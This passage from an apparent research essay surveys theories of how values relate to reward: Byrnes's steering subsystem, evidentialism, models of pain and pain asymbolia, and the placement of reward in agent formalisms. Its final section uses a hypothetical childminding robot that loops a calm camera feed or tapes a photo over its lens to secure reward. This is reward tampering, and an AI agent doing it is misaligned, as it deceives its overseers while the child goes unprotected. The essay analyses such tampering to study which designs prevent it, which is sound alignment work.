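Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on theories of the brain, proposes a way evolution could get around the problem. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, builds a world-model from experience. The steering subsystem, which consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, produces innate reactions and reward signals. The genome specifies the steering subsystem in detail.

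The steering subsystem doesn't contain the concept of a snake, but it can contain a crude detector for something slithering nearby. Byrnes's account of how fear gets from the detector to the concept goes roughly like this:

1. Something slithers past a child. The detector fires, the child's heart races, and the child feels afraid.
2. The child's world-model also has a concept of a snake, perhaps a very new one, and that concept is active at the same moment.
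3. Part of the learning subsystem learns to predict the steering subsystem's reaction from whichever concepts are active, so the snake concept comes to predict fear.
4. Later someone says there may be a snake in the tent. The concept becomes active, the prediction of fear follows, and the steering subsystem reacts to the prediction although there is nothing slithering in sight.

After the fourth step, plans that involve the tent feel bad and plans that avoid it feel better. The detector only had to be right often enough to train the predictor. Once the predictor is trained, the concept can trigger fear in situations the detector would never recognize, including imaginary ones.

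The same process could explain a parent's concern for their child. Crying, a baby's face and the feel of holding a child are simple enough for innate circuits to detect. If these repeatedly train a reaction while the parent is thinking about the child, the thought of the child being cold and alone can trigger the reaction by itself, and so can the thought of the child being poor in thirty years, after the parent is dead. This part of the theory is more speculative, because it is hard to say which detectors would produce concern for someone else's welfare and not just a dislike of the sound of crying.

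A salt experiment that Byrnes has discussed gives his picture some support. In 2013 Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge taught rats that one lever predicted a squirt of disgustingly salty water, and the rats learned to avoid the lever. The researchers then made the rats salt-deficient for the first time in their lives. The rats immediately approached the lever, before they had ever tasted salt while deficient. A stored TD value for the lever would still have been negative. If the rats had instead learned that the lever predicts salt, the steering subsystem could combine that prediction with the body's new need for salt.

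Food doesn't always work that way. Rigoli describes a 1992 study by Bernard Balleine in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for food. Balleine then fed one group until they were full and tested both groups with a lever that no longer delivered food. The full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones. They stopped only after they had earned some food by pressing and eaten it while full. The brain seems able to update some values immediately from the body's needs, but it has to learn others by experience. Neither a fixed table of values nor an all-purpose calculation fits both experiments.

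Human values may even be mainly linguistic concepts. People learn about justice and loyalty largely by hearing others talk about them. They associate these concepts with each other and with words such as "good" and "cruel", and praise or blame for one concept can spread to those associated with it. This would help explain why people's opinions on logically unrelated political questions tend to correlate, and why repeating a slogan can persuade people without an argument.

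Words have no special role in Byrnes's account, and that seems generally right. Someone can value only one of a word's two meanings. People also struggle to put some of their strongest values into words, and some people report very little inner speech. If "linguistic" just means abstract, the disagreement mostly disappears. Language is probably essential for wanting a life insurance policy, but a parent without language could still want a child to be safe.

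### Reward as evidence

In the theories so far, reward shapes what people want. A third answer is that reward is evidence about what they value. Wentworth and Lorell (2024) begin *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* by observing that people talk as if they could be wrong about their own values. A lawyer might say that she thought she wanted this career but discovered that she didn't. She seems to be reporting a mistaken belief, just as she would be if she had been wrong about the salary.

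If people have beliefs about their values, it is puzzling what could count as evidence for those beliefs, since facts about the world don't by themselves determine what anyone should want. Wentworth and Lorell propose that reward signals are the evidence, and that the brain uses them much as it uses any other evidence.

Their example is escamoles, a Mexican dish. Someone tries it, enjoys it, and concludes that escamoles are good. Then she learns that they are ant larvae, and her disgust lowers her estimate of how good they are. Next she hears that they are very healthy. She already values health, so her estimate rises again without any reward signal. Finally she reflects that she would feel disgust at any insect in her mouth, whatever her values were, so she partly reverses the reduction that disgust caused.

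Statisticians call that last step explaining away. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that she begins with a 50% chance that eating escamoles really conflicts with her values, and that disgust occurs 80% of the time if it does and 20% if it doesn't. Feeling disgust then raises the probability of a conflict to 80%. But suppose she realizes that she also has an insect reflex that causes disgust 90% of the time by itself. Disgust would then occur 98% of the time if there is a conflict and 92% if there isn't, so feeling it raises the probability of a conflict only to about 52%. She can still feel disgusted, but she learns almost nothing about her values from it.

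De Font-Reaulx calls his version evidentialism and compares it to vision. The pattern of light on the retina helps the brain estimate how far away an object is, but the estimate is about the distance, not the retina. In the same way, a reward signal updates an estimate of what he calls basic value, which is what the mind aims at.

Formally, a hidden parameter θ determines the basic value u_θ(s, a, s′) of taking action a in situation s and arriving in s′. After each observation o, which may be a reward signal, the agent updates the probabilities it assigns to the possible values of θ. If the agent's model of how signals arise is correct and the signals are not systematically misleading, its beliefs converge on the true θ.

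The brain wouldn't need to do all this Bayesian arithmetic. It could use TD learning and put the signal where the reward normally goes:

V(s) ← V(s) + α × [o + γ × V(s′) − V(s)].

In the simple case where the agent stores a separate value for each situation, this converges on the right values if the signal is correct on average. In symbols, the average of o for a given step must equal u_θ for that step. (The usual conditions for TD learning also apply, such as visiting every situation often enough.)

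Random noise is therefore harmless in the long run. If an apple has a basic value of 1 and the signal is 0.5 half the time and 1.5 the other half, the estimate settles at 1. Bias, however, does not average out. De Font-Reaulx's example of this failure is a mind whose basic value is healthy eating but whose signal is sugar. Suppose a donut has a basic value of −1 and always produces a signal of +2. The more donuts the mind eats, the closer its estimate will get to the wrong value of +2.

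Evidentialism has three advantages over the other two views. It explains how simple innate signals can train the brain without being what the brain aims at. It also avoids the regress about goals, because the ultimate target never changes and what looks like acquiring a new goal is a change in the estimate. Finally, it naturally explains why the parent in the first section refuses the pill. Relief is normally evidence that the child is doing well, but the parent knows that relief from a pill has nothing to do with the child.

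### What is the evidence about?

The sugar case shows the theory's main difficulty. To say that sugar misleads someone about healthy eating, we need a reason to say that healthy eating was the target. An innate liking for sweetness can't be that reason, because it draws people to sugar.

De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that drives motivation in proportion to its size. He imagines a man, Kurt, who optimizes for holiness, and whose behavior we could explain completely even if nothing were holy. So evidentialism does not require values to exist independently of minds, and de Font-Reaulx leaves open whether anything makes an estimate of value accurate. But the convergence result requires a true θ, and if nothing fixes it, there is no fact about whether sugar misled anyone.

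*Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024), a follow-up to Wentworth and Lorell's essay, offers an answer by comparing values to a fictional character. Harry Potter does not exist, yet readers can be right or wrong about him, because thousands of pages make most sense as descriptions of one boy. According to the follow-up, a person's values are real in the same sense if a single consistent set of values compactly summarizes the reward signals their brain receives. Their values change when two sets summarize the signals before and after some event, such as having a child, better than one set does. If one set still summarizes all the signals and the person simply notices something new about it, only their beliefs have changed.

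This means the theory can be refuted, and according to the essay, the skeptic would be right if reward signals turned out not to compress well. But the theory leads to a different conclusion about sugar. If sweet food produces a reward signal every day for fifty years, the most compact summary of the signals will include liking sweetness. On that reading, the person values both sweetness and health, and the donut brings the two into conflict. De Font-Reaulx's example needs a target that the signals could be wrong about forever, and a summary of the signals can't provide one.

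It also isn't clear that good compression would favor this theory over nativism. If innate circuits produce the signals, "sweet, warm, in company and not in pain" might describe them very compactly, and that is the kind of list a nativist would give. Compression would support the evidence view only if a summary using concepts such as the child's safety did better than any list of triggers. No one has recorded a person's reward signals in enough detail to check.

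The essay treats a drug rush as a glitch, like a television screen that suddenly turns half blue. Just as we wouldn't conclude that the object on the screen had turned into a blue square, we shouldn't conclude from a rush that our values have changed. In the comments, Byrnes objects that some people say the drug is awesome and that they want it. He thinks people's descriptions depend on how they feel about the idea of themselves pursuing the drug. Those who find that idea unpleasant, perhaps for social reasons, describe the craving as an intrusion, while those who find it pleasant describe the drug as something they like. On his view, people who call a signal unreliable may be expressing what they want, whereas the essay's theory requires that they have discovered something about the signal.

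Existing experiments don't decide between nativism and evidentialism. In an experiment by Parkinson, rats kept working for a cue after the sugar water it signaled had made them ill, which is hard to explain if the brain updates all its values as a good statistician would. The TD version of evidentialism can explain the result, but only because its update has exactly the same form as ordinary TD learning, so the two make the same predictions. Wanting a donut less after reading "600 calories" doesn't settle the question either, because a nativist can say that the reader now expects to feel worse later and so expects less reward.

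A better test would keep the expected reward the same and change only what people believe about its source. Suppose two groups try a new game after taking a pill that, unknown to them, makes almost anything enjoyable. The experimenters tell one group about the pill, then offer both groups another session with the same pill. If people want the reward signal itself, both groups should be equally keen to play again, since the second session will feel as good as the first. If they treat the signal as evidence about the game, the informed group should be less keen.

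Even then, an evidentialist could explain equal enthusiasm by saying that both groups value having a good time. People do order a second beer knowing that the alcohol made the first hour pleasant. The experiment could count against the theory only if evidentialists said in advance which pleasures are evidence of something else and which are part of what people value.

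## Is pain a sensory signal or a conclusion about the body?

The dislike of pain seems the most likely human value to be about a raw signal. A baby who touches a hot radiator needs no concept of a burn to hate the experience. Nativists include bodily harm in their list of innate signals. It also seems impossible to be wrong about being in pain, whereas a parent can easily be wrong about a child's safety.

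The case that pain is a sensory signal looks weaker once we separate pain from nociception, the nervous system's detection of actual or threatened tissue damage. Nerve endings called nociceptors respond to heat, pressure or chemicals that could injure tissue, and their signals travel up the spinal cord to the brain. Pain is what the person feels. Under general anesthesia, a surgeon's knife still activates the nociceptors, but the patient feels no pain.

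### Damage without pain, and pain without damage

Some people are born unable to feel pain from injuries, as The Philosophers' Magazine's *When Pain Isn't Painful* notes. An acute threat can also suppress pain for a short time, presumably so that an injured animal can get away. *Post-injury pain and behaviour* (Seymour, Crook and Chen, 2023) describes this effect, called stress-induced analgesia. It occurs in animals with very different nervous systems, so it is probably ancient.

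Pain can also occur without an injury to explain it. Neuropathic pain comes from a lesion or disease of the nervous system, so it is poor evidence about the skin or muscle where the person feels it. *A Computational Framework for Understanding the Impact of Prior Experiences* quotes the International Association for the Study of Pain's definition, which allows for such cases because it requires only that the experience be unpleasant and resemble the kind that goes with actual or potential tissue damage. Chronic pain outlasts any acute injury, and around 20% of adults and children report symptoms of it, according to *A Bayesian model for chronic pain* (Eckert, Pabst and Endres, 2022).

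Expectations change how much the same stimulus hurts. Eckert and her coauthors cite an experiment in which a noxious stimulus hurt less when paired with a blue light, which signaled safety, than with a red one, which signaled heat. Placebo pills relieve pain in a similar way.

Onysk, Gregory and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical learning shapes pain perception and prediction independently of external cues*, removed the lights and pills. They gave 27 healthy people sequences of 80 heat pulses whose intensity drifted over time. After each pulse, participants either rated it or predicted the next one. The models that best fitted the answers treated felt pain as a weighted average:

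perceived pain = (1 − γ) × input + γ × expectation.

If the weight on expectation, γ, were 0.3 (an invented value), a pulse of intensity 60 would feel like 54 to someone who expected 40. The participants could have felt the full 60 and reported less, and a study of ratings can't rule that out. But earlier research on placebo effects found that expectations change how signals travel between the brain and the spinal cord, so a change in reporting is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

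So the value can't be about nociception. A nativist could still say it is about pain itself, a signal the brain computes from nociception and other information.

### Pain as a teaching signal

Seymour (2019), in *Pain*, treats the computed pain signal as the brain's internal reinforcement signal for avoiding harm. When a child touches a hot stove, pulling the hand away limits the burn, but most of the benefit comes later, from all the times the child doesn't touch a stove. On this account, pain differs from nociception in the same way that reward differs from the taste of food. The brain uses both pain and reward in temporal-difference learning.

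A signal with that job should not simply report how much damage is occurring. Seymour lists several things that ought to change its strength:

- **Other evidence about the stimulus.** Nociceptive input is noisy, so combining it with prior knowledge gives a better estimate.
- **What the pain predicts.** In experiments by Eroféeva, food reliably followed a painful stimulus. After training, the stimulus produced no defensive reaction, only signs of anticipating food.
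- **Conflict with a more important action.** Reflexes such as limb withdrawal begin early in the pain pathway. To keep running on a hurt leg, an animal may have to suppress the incoming signals in the spinal cord, which reduces the pain as well.
- **How much there is to learn.** A brief pain should be stronger when its cause is uncertain and the person can do something about it. Ongoing pain should weaken while the person is learning how to relieve it, because the useful information is then about relief.

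Zhang, Mano and colleagues (2018), in *The control of tonic pain by active relief learning*, tested the prediction about relief. They kept a hot plate at around 44°C against the arms of 19 people, who learned which button was most likely to bring four seconds of cooling. Participants reported less pain when recent outcomes had surprised them more, which is when they had more to learn. The effect was small (average correlation −0.18, p = 0.048). It was not significant when participants had no control over the cooling, but the difference between the two conditions was not significant either. A second experiment, in which the best choice kept changing, also linked uncertainty to lower pain.

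Zhang's result bears on Seymour's question of whether conscious pain is the brain's best estimate of a harmful stimulus or its best signal for controlling behavior. An estimate of the plate's heat should not depend on how much there is to learn about the buttons, so if the result holds up, pain is at least partly a control signal.

### Pain as a belief about injury

Other researchers focus on the estimate. Eckert and her coauthors use a hidden Markov model, in which a hidden state changes over time and produces observations that are only partly reliable. The state is either "pain" or "no pain," and each observation is either "noxious" or "harmless." The observer's belief about the hidden state determines what it feels.

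Their healthy observer starts with a low expectation of pain, expects any pain to be brief, and can tell noxious input from harmless input. Their chronic pain observer starts with a high expectation of pain, expects it to continue, and associates noxious input only weakly with being in pain. When the researchers gave both observers noxious input and later harmless input, the healthy observer's belief in pain rose and then fell sharply, while the chronic pain observer's belief started high and hardly changed.

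Eckert and colleagues also simulated exposure therapy, in which a patient repeatedly does something frightening, such as lifting a basket of groceries, and finds that it causes no harm. Ten harmless sessions barely helped an observer in the model that could not tell what its sensations meant. The researchers infer that some patients may need to relearn what different sensations indicate before exposure can work. The idea is plausible, but they chose the settings that produced the simulated result and have not yet fitted the model to patients.

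In this model, the word "pain" names both the hidden condition of the body and the experience of inferring it. Mahajan, Dayan and Seymour (2026) separate the two in *Homeostasis after injury*. In their model, the hidden state is injury, and tonic pain (the background ache that persists at rest) is proportional to the probability b that the agent assigns to being injured. Nociceptors supply only part of the evidence. Seymour and colleagues had already pointed out that the brain can also use immune signals, the sight of blood, or a joint that feels loose when it moves.

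The model describes a patient deciding whether to do something demanding, such as going out for groceries. The patient can go, rest, or probe the injury by moving or pressing the sore part. The payoffs are:

| | If injured | If healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Go out | −400 | +100 |
| Rest | +100 | −100 |
| Probe | −4 | 0 |

Suppose b is 0.5. The expected payoff is 0.5 × (−400) + 0.5 × 100 = −150 for going out and 0 for resting. But a patient who knew the truth could get 100 either way, by resting if injured and going out if healthy. Each probe reduces the payoff by only 2 on average, so it is worth probing several times before deciding. This explains why people prod a bruise or keep testing a bad knee even though it hurts.

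The expected cost of 2 is the model's version of phasic pain, the brief pain of pressing on the spot. This pain depends on what the patient believes, so pressing on a fully healed back still hurts somewhat as long as b is above zero.

The same reasoning can trap someone in chronic pain. Mahajan and his coauthors raised the penalty for probing an injury from 4 to 16 and simulated patients who had already healed. These patients often chose to wait for evidence instead of probing, but with the paper's settings, one probe provides about as much evidence as 36 moments of waiting. The patients therefore kept believing they were injured, which in this model means they kept hurting, and they chose rest more often.

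Mahajan and colleagues say that they chose the payoffs rather arbitrarily, and they have not yet modeled data from patients. Their simulated injuries also never heal or worsen. *Neural Associative Skill Memories for safer robotics and modelling human sensorimotor repertoires*, a robotics paper, criticizes such models more broadly for typically depending on an internal model that researchers built by hand. Mahajan and colleagues' identification of tonic pain with the probability of injury is also provisional. If gathering information turns out to reduce tonic pain, they would identify it with the value of a belief state instead. Zhang found a small effect in that direction.

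### An agent that infers its own pain

Petrowski and Gašić (2026), in *Exploration Through Introspection*, put a belief in pain inside a reinforcement learning agent. The agent moves around a grid of 7 × 7 squares and earns 1 point for each step it spends on the food square. It learns from a different number, which the researchers call well-being:

well-being = happiness − w × (belief in pain).

Happiness can combine the food reward, the reward relative to the agent's expectations, and the reward relative to a fixed aspiration level. The weight w sets how much pain matters. The belief comes from a two-state hidden Markov model with settings adapted from Eckert's.

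In the normal version, the initial probability of pain is 0.223. A noxious observation occurs 80% of the time in pain and 10% of the time otherwise. After one noxious observation, Bayes' rule gives

0.223 × 0.8 / (0.223 × 0.8 + 0.777 × 0.1) ≈ 0.70.

Before the next observation, the model allows for the state to have changed. Pain continues with probability 0.3 and begins with probability 0.2, so the new starting point is 0.70 × 0.3 + 0.30 × 0.2 ≈ 0.27. If the next observation is harmless, the belief becomes

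0.27 × 0.2 / (0.27 × 0.2 + 0.73 × 0.9) ≈ 0.08.

The chronic version starts with a belief of 0.777 that it is in pain. Noxious observations occur 60% of the time whether or not it is in pain, so by Bayes' rule they don't change the belief. Pain continues with probability 0.8 and begins with probability 0.7, which gives 0.777 × 0.8 + 0.223 × 0.7 ≈ 0.78, so the belief stays the same whatever the agent observes. In the normal version, even an endless run of noxious observations would raise the belief only to about 0.75.

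Petrowski and Gašić searched more than 312,000 reward functions in each of two worlds for the ones that collected the most food, following the optimal reward framework of Singh, Lewis and Barto. They ran each candidate 300 times. In one world the food moved to another corner every 1,250 steps. The best agents there spent the following average number of steps on the food, out of 5,000:

| What happiness includes | No pain | Normal pain | Chronic pain |
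|---|---|---|---|
| Food reward only | 1,587 | 3,102 | 4,143 |
| Food reward and expectations | 2,371 | 3,814 | 4,215 |
| Aspiration level only | 4,171 | 4,173 | 4,178 |
| All three | 4,195 | 4,210 | 4,236 |

When the food did not move, adding normal pain to an agent with food reward and expectations raised its score from 1,973 to 2,296 out of 2,500. Adding chronic pain instead raised it to 2,295.

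Petrowski and Gašić attribute these large gains to self-awareness, but the agent has no body to injure. An observation counts as "noxious" when the agent's happiness score is below zero, and as "harmless" otherwise. If happiness includes only the food reward, it is never below zero, so the normal-pain agent in the table's top row never received a noxious observation. Its score nearly doubled even though its belief in pain would have settled at about 0.05.

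That agent's improvement must have come from the almost constant penalty. If an agent's estimates start at zero, as they usually do, a small penalty on every step makes familiar squares look worse than untried ones, so the agent explores more. An aspiration level also subtracts a constant, which explains why pain added almost nothing for agents that already had one. The best agent with pain did about 1% better than the best agent without it, but the agents with pain also had an extra weight for the search to tune.

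Petrowski and Gašić compare the chronic agent to someone seeking relief from addiction, because its well-being is negative except on the food, where it reaches about zero. In the version with only the food reward, the belief of 0.78 times a pain weight of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.70, which the food's reward of 0.7 cancels. Any agent with a constant penalty of that size would show the same pattern, so the resemblance to addiction is weak evidence about people. They acknowledge that they used a simple baseline, which explores at random, and that the model's probabilities never change with experience.

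### Pain that doesn't bother people

Pain asymbolia, a rare effect of brain damage, seems to contradict the assumption in all these models that pain is bad for whoever has it. Patients smile or laugh while a doctor pricks them hard enough to draw blood, and often offer another part of the body to be pricked. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* puts the number of reported cases at about 30 since Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described the first in 1928.

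Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda examined six patients in 1988 and gave three of them electric shocks of increasing strength. *Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain* (Griffith and Kind, 2023) reports that the patients first called the shock painful at 5.1 milliamps on average, compared with 3.9 for five healthy people. The patients' pain endurance, the gap between the first painful shock and the first intolerable one, was over 600% greater than the healthy people's.

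The philosopher Nikola Grahek concluded in 2007 that these patients feel pain without its painfulness. If he is right, ordinary pain combines a sensation with something that makes it matter. Griffith and Kind doubt that the patients feel pain at all. One patient said that a pinprick hurt but that she didn't know what the feeling was, and wondered whether it was her heart. Two others remembered someone inflicting pain on them but said they hadn't felt it. Many of the patients had trouble understanding language, so their answers are hard to interpret.

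Duval and Klein (2025), in *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain*, reply that some patients had no language problems and still called the experience pain. People on morphine often say their pain is still there but no longer bothers them, and such reports are far more common than asymbolia. Griffith and Kind also argue that if pain necessarily has several components, a single component can't be pain. Duval and Klein accept this, but suggest pain may have typical features and no necessary ones, just as a person on dialysis is still human without working kidneys.

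The anatomy is uncertain too. Berthier's team linked asymbolia to damage around the insula, a region deep in the side of the brain. But *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* reports that no study has replicated the finding, and its patient still responded emotionally to pain despite damage to the insula on both sides. Some asymbolic patients probably feel pain, but the cases are too few and too messy to support a theory of pain by themselves.

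Their behavior when nothing is hurting them may be more informative. Berthier's patients failed to react properly to threatened punches and needles moving towards their eyes. *Pain suffering and the self* adds that five of the six ignored verbal threats and they seemed unable to learn to protect themselves. Someone who had merely stopped minding pain would still want to protect their eyes. Colin Klein therefore argues in *What pain asymbolia really shows* (2015) that these patients have lost the capacity to care about their bodily integrity. On his view, pain normally bothers people partly because they care about their bodies.

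### What is a pain about?

Philosophers disagree about whether pain is a sensory signal or a conclusion about the body. On the qualia theory, the unpleasantness of pain is simply how it feels and need not be about anything, so what we dislike is a sensation. *Painful Reasons* objects that the theory leaves out how pain justifies beliefs, desires and actions directed at the body. A sharp pain in your ankle gives you a reason to think your ankle is hurt, to want it to heal, and to take your weight off it.

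Representationalists say that pain represents something, usually damage in a particular part of the body. On this view a pain can be mistaken, as when someone feels pain in an amputated leg. But representing damage isn't enough to make an experience unpleasant, since you can look at an X-ray of your own broken arm and feel nothing. Evaluativists explain the unpleasantness by adding that pain represents the damage as bad for you.

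Imperativists, including Klein, think pain is a command, such as "Protect this ankle!" We can obey or ignore a command, but it can't be true or false. Manolo Martínez's *Grahek-Style Imperativism* develops a version of this view from Grahek's work. Klein's version fits asymbolia fairly well, because people who no longer care about their bodies have little reason to obey orders to protect them. It is less clear why a command should feel awful, since we can ignore a stranger who shouts "Sit down!" without suffering much.

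Each of these theories has a rough counterpart in the computational models, but the models don't show which theory is right. In Mahajan's model, the probability of injury represents the state of the body, and the expected cost of probing evaluates that state. Seymour's control signal is closer to a command. A brain could compute all three, so a theory that identifies pain with only one of them may be too simple.

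### The sensation or the body?

Painkillers are the best argument that people dislike the sensation itself. Someone with a broken arm takes them knowing that they won't mend the bone. If pain were bad only because of the damage it represents, painkillers would remove the warning and leave everything that was bad. The patient might want to sleep or work, but people also want an anesthetic for ten minutes of drilling at the dentist, when the main difference is how the ten minutes feel. Most people would take a pill that stopped a toothache without treating the tooth, whereas the parent in the first section had no reason to take a pill that produced confidence in the child's safety.

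Mahajan's simulated patient has no reason to take a pill that lowers its belief in an injury without providing any evidence, because every payoff in the model depends on the true state of the injury, not on pain itself. Suppose the patient believes there is a 50% chance of injury, and the pill reduces that belief to zero. Going out would then seem to be worth +100, but its expected payoff would still be −150. By contrast, the reward of Petrowski and Gašić's agent includes the belief in pain directly, so anything that lowered the belief would increase the reward.

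People dislike being in pain, and they separately want their bodies to be intact. Even patients who will be under anesthesia care a great deal whether the surgeon operates on the correct leg. The dislike of pain is the closest example so far of a value about a signal, but what people dislike is an experience that depends on expectations, context and probably beliefs about injury. They care much less about the raw signal from the nerves, since patients don't object to their nociceptors firing while they are under anesthesia.

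## Where does feedback from the environment enter the agent, and what follows from each choice?

In Petrowski and Gašić's model, the agent's reward depends on a belief about pain, while the payoffs of Mahajan's simulated patient depend on the injury itself. Anyone who builds a formal model of an agent has to make a choice like this. We can describe most of these models as an agent that predicts where each action a would lead and picks the action with the highest expected score, E[score | a]. The models differ in what goes into the score.

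As a test case, suppose a robot is minding a child while a camera shows the child on a screen. If the robot tends the child, the child has a 0.9 chance of being safe, and the screen shows a calm picture exactly when the child is safe, because the camera works. If the robot instead plays a loop of an earlier evening on the screen, a calm picture is certain, but nobody is looking after the child, and the chance of safety falls to 0.5.

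### Reward from outside, reward from inside

In standard reinforcement learning, the reward arrives from the environment together with everything else the agent observes. Each observation is a pair, o = (õ, r), where r is the reward and õ is the rest, and the score is the total reward up to some horizon:

score = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_m.

Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an idealized agent that no computer could run exactly, uses the same score. It considers every program that could be producing its observations, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected total.

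Nothing in the child's bedroom produces a numerical reward, so someone has to build the part that does. Mathewson (2024) points out in *The Reward Problem* that this is true even of the field's standard test problems. In Cart Pole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, "the environment" rewards the agent for keeping the pole up because a person wrote code that does so. Placing reward in the environment lets researchers compare several agents on one external score. But if the builder's code reads the screen and gives a reward of 1 for a calm picture, the robot will loop the picture, because looping has an expected reward of 1 and tending the child has an expected reward of 0.9.

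Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, argue that this picture is seriously misleading for animals, whose reward signals always come from inside them, for example from the dopamine system. They divide the agent's surroundings into an external environment and an internal one. Sensations pass from the first to the second, where a "critic" turns the animal's condition x into reward:

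r = c(x).

Evolution selects the critic, and an optimal critic gives agents the highest average fitness across the environments they might be born into. Singh and colleagues searched for such critics by simulation. Their agent lived for 75,000 steps on a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for each step it was not hungry. Drinking did not directly increase fitness, but the agent could not eat while thirsty.

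They tried 3,240 reward functions. The best one gave the following rewards:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one penalized thirst while the agent was hungry, and a penalty of about 0.04 worked best. So a reward that evolution would favor can include things that do not count directly toward fitness. This helps the nativist, whose account needs innate rewards for company and novelty as well as for food.

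Moving the critic inside the robot doesn't stop the looping. A critic that receives only the screen image still predicts 0.9 for tending and 1 for looping. If its input also included the sound of crying, the critic would be harder to fool, because the robot would have to fake the sound too.

### Utility over histories

Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) drops the reward signal. The designer writes a utility function U over whole histories h of actions and observations, and the agent picks the action with the highest

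Σ P(h | a) × U(h).

The environment's feedback now enters only as part of the history. The agent judges every possible future by the utility function it has when it chooses, and it receives no reward number from outside that it could take control of.

That helps only with a good utility function. If U is 1 when the last picture is calm, the robot loops the picture as before. Since histories include actions, the designer can set U to 0 whenever the robot has played a loop, so that tending scores 0.9 and looping scores 0. But the designer has to think of every trick in advance, because a robot that is forbidden to loop the picture can still tape a photograph over the lens.

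Dewey's answer is to let the agent learn which utility function is right. His "value learner" considers many candidates and weights each by its probability given the history, so the score of a history becomes

Σ P(U | h) × U(h).

The forum post *value learners and wireheading* explains why this blocks the traditional kind of wireheading. The agent's utility function changes through an abstract rule, P(U | h), and no action can overwrite that rule inside the agent's predictions. But someone still has to write the rule, and if it counts a calm picture as evidence for an easily satisfied utility function, the robot has a new reason to produce calm pictures.

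Assigning utilities to histories also raises a technical problem that ordinary rewards tend to hide. Some programs in AIXI's collection predict a few observations and then nothing more. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, note that researchers sometimes interpret the missing probability as a chance of death. A designer therefore has to decide what utility to assign to an unfinished history.

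### Utility over states in the agent's model

Bill Hibbard noticed that he cared about his dogs when he couldn't see or hear them. He believed they were resting in the kitchen, and that belief came from his model of the house. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), he gives artificial agents the same structure. The agent first finds the model q that best explains its history, by maximizing P(h | q) × P(q). It then computes utility from the hidden states z of that model:

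u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u(h, z).

For the robot, this reduces to the probability that the child is safe. Tending scores 0.9 and looping scores 0.5, so the robot tends the child.

The agent still uses feedback from the environment, but as evidence about the child. Hibbard stresses that this evidence must include the agent's own actions. If the agent sees a calm picture after tending, the child is certainly safe, but if it sees one after looping, the chance that the child is safe stays at 0.5. An agent that kept only the pictures could not tell these cases apart.

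Hibbard's utility is still a function of the history, so Dewey's can express anything it can. In practice, though, with Hibbard's the designer no longer has to list the ways a sensor can be fooled. A robot that understands how a photograph taped over its camera affects the image already knows that the image is no longer evidence about the child.

The price is that the designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard suggests supplying descriptions, images or recordings of the things that matter, which the agent then matches to structures in whatever model it learns. Until the model is good enough, a separate training utility rewards learning. If nothing in the model matches, the agent fails or keeps looking, and if the designer knows nothing about the environment, the method can't start. (It is a further question what happens to the utility function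 when a better model no longer contains the structure it matched.)

Hibbard supports his claim with two worked examples but does not prove it for a broad class of agents. In his shorter note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he also concedes that the approach requires an accurate model. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself trying to dry his hair. He adds that an agent with such a poor model would have simpler problems than wireheading.

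### Scoring the belief

Hibbard's agent differs from one that gets its score from a belief, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose the engineer trains an estimator, a program that takes evidence as input and outputs a probability that the child is safe. The robot's score is that probability.

If the estimator is given the robot's action, the choice is the same as before. After tending, it reports 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, for an average of 0.9. After looping, it reports 0.5 whatever the screen shows. In general, when an estimator correctly applies Bayes' rule to all the robot's information, the average of its later reports equals the robot's present probability, so the robot can't expect to gain by manipulating the evidence.

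If the estimator receives only the picture and treats it as live, looping earns a report of 1, so the robot loops. Training the estimator to discount calm pictures, even heavily, doesn't prevent this as long as they still earn the higher report. Let e(calm) and e(alarming) be its reports for the two pictures. Looping earns e(calm), while tending earns 0.9 × e(calm) + 0.1 × e(alarming), which is lower whenever e(calm) is greater than e(alarming). To prevent looping, the estimator needs information about this particular loop.

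An agent that can alter its own beliefs has the same problem if its score depends on what it will later believe about the child, because it can raise the score by changing the belief. Scoring the agent on its present estimate of how the child will be later avoids this problem.

### Preferences as probabilities

Active inference, a theory of perception and action developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, tries to do without reward. The agent has a model that predicts the outcome of each action, and a probability distribution that describes the outcomes it prefers. It chooses actions whose predicted outcomes are close to the preferred ones. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) observe in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* that researchers have hardly studied how to choose these preferences.

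The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a prediction Q and a preference C, it is

D(Q ‖ C) = Σ Q × ln(Q / C),

which is 0 when the two match and grows as they separate. The agent picks the action with the lowest expected free energy, G. If the preferences are about observations,

G = D(Q(o | a) ‖ C(o)) + ambiguity,

and if they are about states,

G = D(Q(s | a) ‖ C(s)) + ambiguity.

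Ambiguity is the average uncertainty about which observation a state will produce. It steers the agent towards states it can recognize when it reaches them.

Researchers use both forms. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) derives the formula for preferences over states but mentions that the software it describes uses preferences over outcomes. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) uses states. Torresan and colleagues report that in several applications, researchers treat a high reward signal as the observation the agent prefers, which is the first placement in this section.

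Champion, Bowman and colleagues show in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* that we can't in general translate preferences over observations into preferences over states. We can translate preferences over states, C(s), into preferences over observations, C(o), because the model specifies how likely each observation is in each state. The formula is C(o) = A × C(s), where A is the table of those likelihoods.

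Their example has two states and two observations. In terms of the child, imagine a poor camera that shows a calm picture 60% of the time when the child is safe and 40% of the time when the child is in trouble. Suppose the agent prefers a calm picture 80% of the time, and we ask what preference over states would produce this. The equation is

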